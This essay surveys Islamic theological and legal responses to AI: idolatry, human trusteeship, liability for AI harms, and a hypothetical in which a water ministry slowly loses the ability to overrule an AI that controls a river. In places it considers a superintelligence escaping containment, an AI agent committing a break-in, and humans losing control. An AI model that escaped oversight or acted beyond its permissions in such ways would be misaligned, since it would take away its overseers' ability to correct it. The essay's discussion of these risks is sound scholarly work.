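Even if a machine cannot hold the human office, people could leave the work of that office to machines. *ASI as the New God* (2024), a speculative preprint, predicts that they would do so willingly, because an artificial superintelligence could win their trust by solving their problems. It describes a hypothetical "digital shepherd" that guides society with algorithms and live data. It compares this shepherd with Joseph, who managed Egypt's food through seven years of famine, and with al-Razzaq, "the Provider", one of God's names in Islam.

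The prediction is plausible, since people often come to rely on whoever feeds them. Few Muslims would accept the comparisons, though, because Joseph ran the storehouses as a prophet who answered to God, and al-Razzaq (the Provider) is a name of God. In Islamic terms, someone who depended on a machine as a believer depends on God would be committing idolatry.

### Pharaoh's sorcerers and the golden calf

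*The Future and the Artificial* (Yaqub Chaudhary, 2024) explains this danger through two stories about Moses. Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre for the study of intelligence, wrote the essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute was collecting religious views of what a good future with AI would look like. Chaudhary distrusts that question because it assumes that companies will impose AI on everyone and leaves people only to "negotiate the terms of the surrender".

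In the first story, Pharaoh's sorcerers seem to turn staffs and ropes into living snakes, which helps convince his subjects of his power. Chaudhary compares AI engineers to the sorcerers because they too make lifeless things appear to act on their own. Sorcerers also have to hide how the trick works, and he says that people likewise do not see the enormous computing infrastructure behind AI or the workers around the world whose labour helps train the systems.

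In the second story, Moses is away on a mountain when a man called al-Samiri persuades the Israelites to melt down their gold and make a calf. The calf makes a lowing sound, and they worship it. Chaudhary compares the gold to humanity's books, art and ideas, which companies break into fragments and recast as AI models. He thinks some people now venerate these models.

The stories of the snakes and the calf describe two kinds of surrender. Pharaoh was behind the snakes, so people who gave in to AI of this sort would be giving in to its owners. Chaudhary worries about this a good deal, describing hidden actors who use AI assistants to bend people's will towards the highest bidder. In the story of the calf, the Israelites submitted to something they had made themselves. A superintelligence that its owners could not control would be more like the calf, except that it would have real power.

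That difference weakens the comparison. In the Quran, God asks whether the Israelites did not see that the calf could not answer them, guide them, or do them harm or good (7:148, 20:89). A language model can answer, and a system that runs a hospital can do both harm and good. Chaudhary calls AI's intelligence hollow, but a machine without a mind might still give excellent advice. Muslims therefore need a reason not to worship AI that holds even if AI is useful. Pharaoh's case provides one. He could speak, reward and kill, but he was not a god, because God had created him like everyone else.

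Obedience alone can also amount to idolatry. In a hadith that al-Tirmidhi recorded but whose transmission he doubted, a convert from Christianity protests that Christians had never worshipped their monks. Muhammad replies that they did, by accepting whatever the monks declared lawful or unlawful. By this standard, someone who lets a machine decide what is right and wrong might be worshipping it, though a driver who follows its directions is not.

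Chaudhary's remedy is to keep both individuals and whole communities free to refuse AI without disadvantage. The story of the calf shows why he includes both. Moses's brother Aaron warned the Israelites that the calf was a test, but they overpowered him and almost killed him (20:90, 7:150). His refusal kept him innocent but did not stop the others from worshipping the calf.

Chaudhary does not mention what happened to the sorcerers. When Moses's staff swallowed their snakes, they immediately believed in God and defied Pharaoh, although he threatened to crucify them (7:117–126). They knew how their own trick worked, so they could see that Moses was not performing one. AI engineers may likewise be the first to notice when a system is no longer a trick, and some could refuse to keep building it.

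### Trustees and owners

The essay does not discuss the khalifa or the trust of 33:72. The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane bases his ethics of trusteeship on that verse, which he pairs with 7:172, where God asks Adam's descendants whether he is their Lord and they testify that he is. Abderrahmane concludes that people hold everything they have as trustees, including their bodies, knowledge and power over nature, and must ask what God, the real owner, wants.

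Fatima Ali and four co-authors applied this to AI in 2025. Most Islamic writing on AI ethics relies on legal maxims and on the objectives of Islamic law (*maqasid*), which are to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Ali and her co-authors argue that these tools were developed by jurists for legal problems and have limits when applied to the ethics of new technology. They propose three covenants, called ontological, epistemological and existential, that together cover people's responsibility towards God, knowledge and creation.

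The two approaches could lead to different decisions about AI. A jurist who weighs benefits against harms might let an AI decide which patients a hospital treats first, if it saved more lives. A trustee would also ask whether the hospital was entitled to hand the decision over. But people cannot work out from trusteeship alone which decisions they must keep. Some decisions can be handed over without betraying God's trust, as when passengers leave the flying to a pilot.

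### Developers as shepherds

*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) offers more definite rules. The Yaqeen Institute, an American organisation that writes about Islam for a wide audience, published it in June 2026. The paper begins with Muhammad's saying that everyone is a shepherd and responsible for their flock. The preprint made the machine the shepherd, but this paper gives that role to the developers and executives whose tools influence billions of people. AbuTaleb and colleagues want engineers to regard their work as a form of khilafa.

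Their main example is the fatwa, a scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law. They would let AI pass on settled rulings and help scholars search texts, but not decide new questions or someone's personal case. Their reasons include errors, bias and the machine's lack of spiritual insight. Their best argument, which does not depend on what a machine is like inside, is that a scholar can explain how he reached a ruling and must answer for it before God and the community, but nobody can do this for a ruling produced by opaque statistics.

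This argument would still apply if AI gave better rulings than scholars, and it could apply equally to judges and ministers. AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite a legal principle of blocking paths to harm. They argue that even if developers stopped current systems from making major errors, Muslims who used them for fatwas might gradually lose the habit of consulting living scholars without ever deciding to.

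AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the Islamic law of liability to harm caused by machines. Someone who causes harm directly is liable even if the act was permitted. Someone who causes it indirectly is liable only if the act was impermissible and clearly connected to the harm. An AI cannot count as either a direct or an indirect causer, because both must be mukallafs, people accountable under Islamic law. The programmer, the company that deployed the system or the user must therefore pay, depending on how the harm came about.

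According to a well-known hadith, nobody owes compensation for an injury that an animal causes, though jurists made exceptions for careless owners. AbuTaleb and colleagues do not accept unpredictability as an excuse for harm caused by AI. They say AI is unlike a trained dog or a small child because designers can build limits into it, such as checks on its answers or required human approval for its actions. They think harm usually occurs because companies rush immature systems into risky settings.

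That is persuasive for a chatbot that a company released too early, but less so for a far more capable system. AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that even a language model's creators cannot fully explain why it gives a particular response. A farmer can fence in a bull without understanding it, but a fence is less reliable against something clever enough to open the gate. If no available safeguard would contain a superintelligence, their rule against knowingly exposing people to foreseeable harm would seem to forbid releasing it.

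### The archer and the arrow

In *Yapay Zekâda Eylemin Teolojik Açıdan Sorumluluğu* ("Theological Responsibility for Action in Artificial Intelligence", 2025), Seyithan Can of Siirt University in Turkey also holds humans responsible, but he argues from kalam. He uses the theory of *tawlid*, or generated acts, which the Mu'tazili theologian Bishr ibn al-Mu'tamir (died 825) first proposed. A generated act is one that a person brings about through another act, such as moving a key by moving a hand.

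The standard example is an archer who shoots an arrow and dies before it lands. Most Mu'tazilis said that the arrow's flight and the wound were still his acts, since he had done everything needed to cause them. They accepted that a person's acts could still have such effects a hundred years after his death. The Maturidis thought that God creates the flight and the wound, but they held that an archer who meant to cause the wound owed compensation in this life and deserved punishment in the next.

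The Ash'aris rejected tawlid altogether. They argued that anyone with power over an act also has power over its opposite, so an archer who made the arrow fly should be able to stop it in mid-air. Can finds that they left the archer's responsibility unclear. That may be true of their theology, but Ash'ari jurists still held murderers responsible, even though Ash'ari theology taught that God had created the wound.

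According to Can, whatever an AI does is a generated act of the scientists who built it, even when the AI acts autonomously. He also mentions, but does not adopt, a view that would make developers much less responsible. Mu'ammar ibn Abbad (died 830), an early Mu'tazili, attributed such effects to the instruments that produce them, not to God or the person. Few Mu'tazilis adopted this view.

Unlike an arrow, an AI agent chooses its route. When another person makes a free choice, responsibility usually passes to them. If a man leaves his neighbour's gate open and a thief walks in, the thief answers for the theft. But if an AI agent is not a mukallaf, it cannot take the blame for its choices, so the blame must fall on a human. If Khalaf is right that machines cannot hold the office, then people cannot use them as scapegoats either. If a machine ever did come under taklif, its makers could try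 to blame it.

### Acts that nobody foresaw

Can admits that holding people responsible for acts they could not foresee is a serious theological problem. He answers that scientists already know all the dangers AI could pose, because researchers have discussed them so thoroughly. He adds that developers can claim good intentions only once they have removed every danger.

Neither claim is credible as it stands. Researchers can know that a system might do something dangerous without knowing what it will do, and hardly any medicine or bridge would pass a test that required removing every danger. As Can acknowledges, the old schools never discussed autonomous machines, and he is assuming how they would have judged them.

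He could reach much of his conclusion with a weaker claim. Someone who releases a tiger in a crowded market can easily predict that it will attack somebody, even if they cannot predict whom. Similarly, a company that gives an agent a goal, an internet connection and little supervision can be responsible for a break-in it did not specifically expect. Once one agent has broken in somewhere, later developers have less excuse for failing to foresee it.

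The harder case is a developer who tested a system carefully and released it with sensible limits, but whose system then caused a kind of harm nobody had thought of. The Quran separates what a person owes from whether they are to blame, two questions that Can tends to combine. Someone who kills a believer by accident owes compensation to the family and an act of atonement (4:92), yet God does not blame people for honest mistakes (33:5). AbuTaleb and colleagues likewise note that a person can be legally liable without having sinned. The careful developer might therefore have to pay the victims without deserving punishment from God.

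When many people contribute to a system, it can also be unclear who is responsible for the harm it does. Can imagines an armed drone for which one firm built the autonomous system, another the aircraft and a third the algorithm that determines when it fires. If the drone kills a civilian, each firm can blame the others. Saying that "the scientists" are responsible does not settle which of them should be held responsible. Can also endorses a European Parliament recommendation to hold producers, operators, owners or users liable. That position is closer to the one held by AbuTaleb and colleagues than to his own conclusion.

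### A river that nobody can control

Suppose a dry country has one large river, and its water ministry asks an AI how to divide the water among cities, farms and power stations. At first officials check every recommendation. They find that the AI is nearly always right and that their corrections make matters worse, so they let it open and close the gates itself. Farmers plant crops according to its forecasts. The ministry does not replace its engineers when they retire.

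Fifteen years later, the minister still has the legal right to overrule the AI, but nobody knows what would happen if she did. A wrong order could flood a valley or leave a city without water. The country wastes far less water than before, but one village's canal has been shut for years, and no one can tell the villagers why. They get their water by lorry.

In this case, humans have lost rule over the river without anyone seizing it. If khalifa means only "successor", they have lost little else, because they still succeed the jinn or earlier generations on the earth. Even so, according to 10:14 God makes people successors to see how they behave, and later officials have fewer decisions about the river that could show this. If Saleem is right that khalifa means someone with power, humans have lost part of what made them khalifa.

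The loss is greater if the khalifa is God's deputy. Al-Tabari thought the khalifa judges among creatures on God's behalf, and the villagers now have no judge who can act on their grievance. This is a loss even if the AI has a good reason for closing the canal, perhaps that the soil there wastes water. God told David to judge between people, and a machine's fair allocation does not carry out a command God gave to a human being. If God cared only about how much water each village received, he could have sent it himself and would not have needed a khalifa.

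If the trust is taklif, the ministry has not transferred any of it, because the machine has no duties to God. The officials still have their own duties and have made them harder to carry out. If the trust is reason or free choice, people still have that, though they use it on smaller matters. A severe drought might have excused the first handover, as an emergency excuses a trustee who leaves a deposit with a neighbour, but the ministry went another fourteen years without trying to take back control of the river.

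Ameli, a professor of communications at the University of Tehran, would probably be torn over the river case. In *Quranic Strategies and Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, he welcomes AI that relieves suffering and protects the natural world. He also thinks that the Quran rejects any monopoly that takes away human choice, and that automating the small details of life undermines the freedom that makes good actions valuable. He considers a corrupt system worse than individual wrongdoing, so he would presumably object in the end.

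His point about small details goes too far, since piped water automates the work of fetching water from a well and leaves people no less free to be good. But deciding who goes short in a drought is a moral choice, and the ministry has automated that decision as well as the river's gates.

### Whether the officials remain answerable

Al-Mawardi, the jurist who wrote the manual on the caliphate, lived when the Buyids, a dynasty of military commanders, controlled the caliphs in Baghdad. He allowed a caliph to delegate nearly everything to a vizier, provided that the caliph reviewed what the vizier did. If an aide came to dominate the caliph, the caliph kept his office, and the aide's decisions could stand if they were just and followed religion. Otherwise, the caliph had to seek help to end the aide's control.

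He was writing about one ruler, not humanity, but his rules fit the river case well. The officials did nothing wrong by using the AI's recommendations while they could still review them, but they were wrong to let that ability lapse. They still hold their commission, and they now have a duty to find out whether the AI has treated the village unjustly and, if it has, to look for a way to regain control.

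Al-Mawardi held, however, that a caliph captured by unbelievers kept his office only while there was hope of freeing him. Once that hope had gone, Muslims were to choose someone else. If humans had no hope of ever regaining control from a superintelligence, a strict reader might conclude that they had lost their office too. But Muslims could replace a captive caliph because other candidates were free, and humans have no such replacement unless God appoints one.

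The first minister, who let the AI run the gates, is in the archer's position. She may die before the canal closes, but on the Mu'tazili and Maturidi accounts she could still be responsible for what followed from her decision. A hadith in Muslim's collection supports this, saying that whoever starts a bad practice bears the burden of those who follow it. How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have known. Losing the ability to overrule the system was much easier to foresee than the closure of one particular canal.

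Her successors can appeal to 2:286, which says that God does not charge a soul beyond its capacity. If they cannot overrule the AI, they are not to blame for failing to do so. But this excuse does not cover people who caused their own incapacity. Most jurists require a drunkard to make up the prayers he missed, even though he was too drunk to perform them. The officials who let the engineers go are like the drunkard. Those who joined later did not cause the incapacity, but they still answer for whatever they can do, such as training new engineers or practising manual control on a small canal.

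They may also find that switching the AI off would do serious harm. Theologians discussed a similar problem about a man who has trespassed deep into someone else's land and cannot leave without trespassing further. Abu Hashim al-Jubba'i (died 933), a Mu'tazili, thought the man did wrong whether he stayed or left. Most others said he had a duty to leave, which seems the more useful answer for the ministry. It should withdraw by the route that does the least harm.

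The case also shows the limits of two proposed safeguards. A village cannot take its share of the river out of the system the way a family can refuse an AI tutor, so the refusal that Chaudhary wants to protect would have to be made nationally, and early. Requiring a person to approve each allocation would achieve little if officials signed whatever appeared on the screen. The standard that AbuTaleb and colleagues apply to scholars is better, because officials would have to give the villagers a reason, and to do that they would have to understand the decision.

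### What Muslim institutions have asked for

Muslim institutions have asked for something like this in religious matters. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of how well language models know and reason about Islamic law, reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet what AI produces on religious questions. The academy's opinion carries weight because it advises the member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, but this account of it is brief and second-hand.

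An article in the journal of Diyanet, Turkey's state directorate of religious affairs, argues that religions will not object to AI as an ethical and reliable tool that helps people with their responsibility to build and improve the earth. It objects to treating AI as a new god, because a machine depends on human-made hardware and software and will not last for ever. It leaves open whether intelligent systems should count as subjects or objects, and says kalam should lead the inquiry. The article does not necessarily represent the directorate's official position.

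In Malaysia, the idea of the khalifa has reached government policy. Jalil, Siren and Hassan (2025), in *Pembangunan Insan dan AI* ("Human Development and AI"), report that the national guidelines on AI describe humans as khalifas who must use God's resources ethically, and say that Islam stresses human authority over AI systems. They also complain that the guidelines are based on principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the European Commission and lack an Islamic framework. Both descriptions could be accurate if the guidelines mention the khalifa but take their rules from elsewhere.

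These positions mostly concern how people should use AI, not whether anyone should build a superintelligence. In 2023 the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, led by the Mauritanian jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah, joined Catholic and Jewish leaders in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which asks for principles such as transparency and accountability. The institute that published Chaudhary's essay has gone further. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The institute counts "faith leaders" among the supporters, but that phrase is too general to show what any Muslim council thinks.

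A Muslim council could easily find grounds for such a ban in the principle of blocking the paths to harm. It might want to act early because, in the river example, the ministry could have refused the AI with little trouble in the first year but only at great risk in the fifteenth.

### Building humanity's replacement

Some people in the technology industry seem content for humanity to give way to machines. Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, an opinion piece by a retired Moroccan-American professor, quotes Elon Musk's 2019 remark that humanity could be seen as a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. The professor concludes that AI's makers want to displace Adam and replace his descendants with immortal machines. He traces this ambition to medieval Christians who hoped that useful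 crafts would restore the powers Adam lost in the Fall.

The piece is a polemic, and it exaggerates when it claims that scientists and technologists increasingly agree that machines will replace the human race. Its evidence is mostly striking quotations from a few enthusiasts. But it comes closer than the other works to treating AI as a people who would take humanity's place. The professor notes that God chose creatures of mud over flawless angels as his vicegerents, and likens the new machines to Satan, who refused to prostrate to Adam.

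The comparison with Iblis (Satan) fits some of the machines' admirers better than the machines themselves, because Iblis disobeyed God's command to bow to Adam and God has given machines no such command. The professor quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who called the human body a "bloody mess of organic matter" and the brain a "meat machine". Minsky judged humans by their material, as Iblis did when he looked down on Adam's clay. But Iblis claimed the higher rank for himself, whereas these admirers would give it to machines.

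He does not cite the verses in which God threatens to replace one people with another, and those verses would not support the makers of such a machine. Jalil and colleagues infer from 10:73, about the survivors of Noah's flood, that the khilafa can pass to another group, but in that verse God himself saved the survivors and gave them the position. People who built their own successors would be trying to make an appointment that the Quran reserves for God. They might lose the earth as a result, and they would still have to answer for giving it away.
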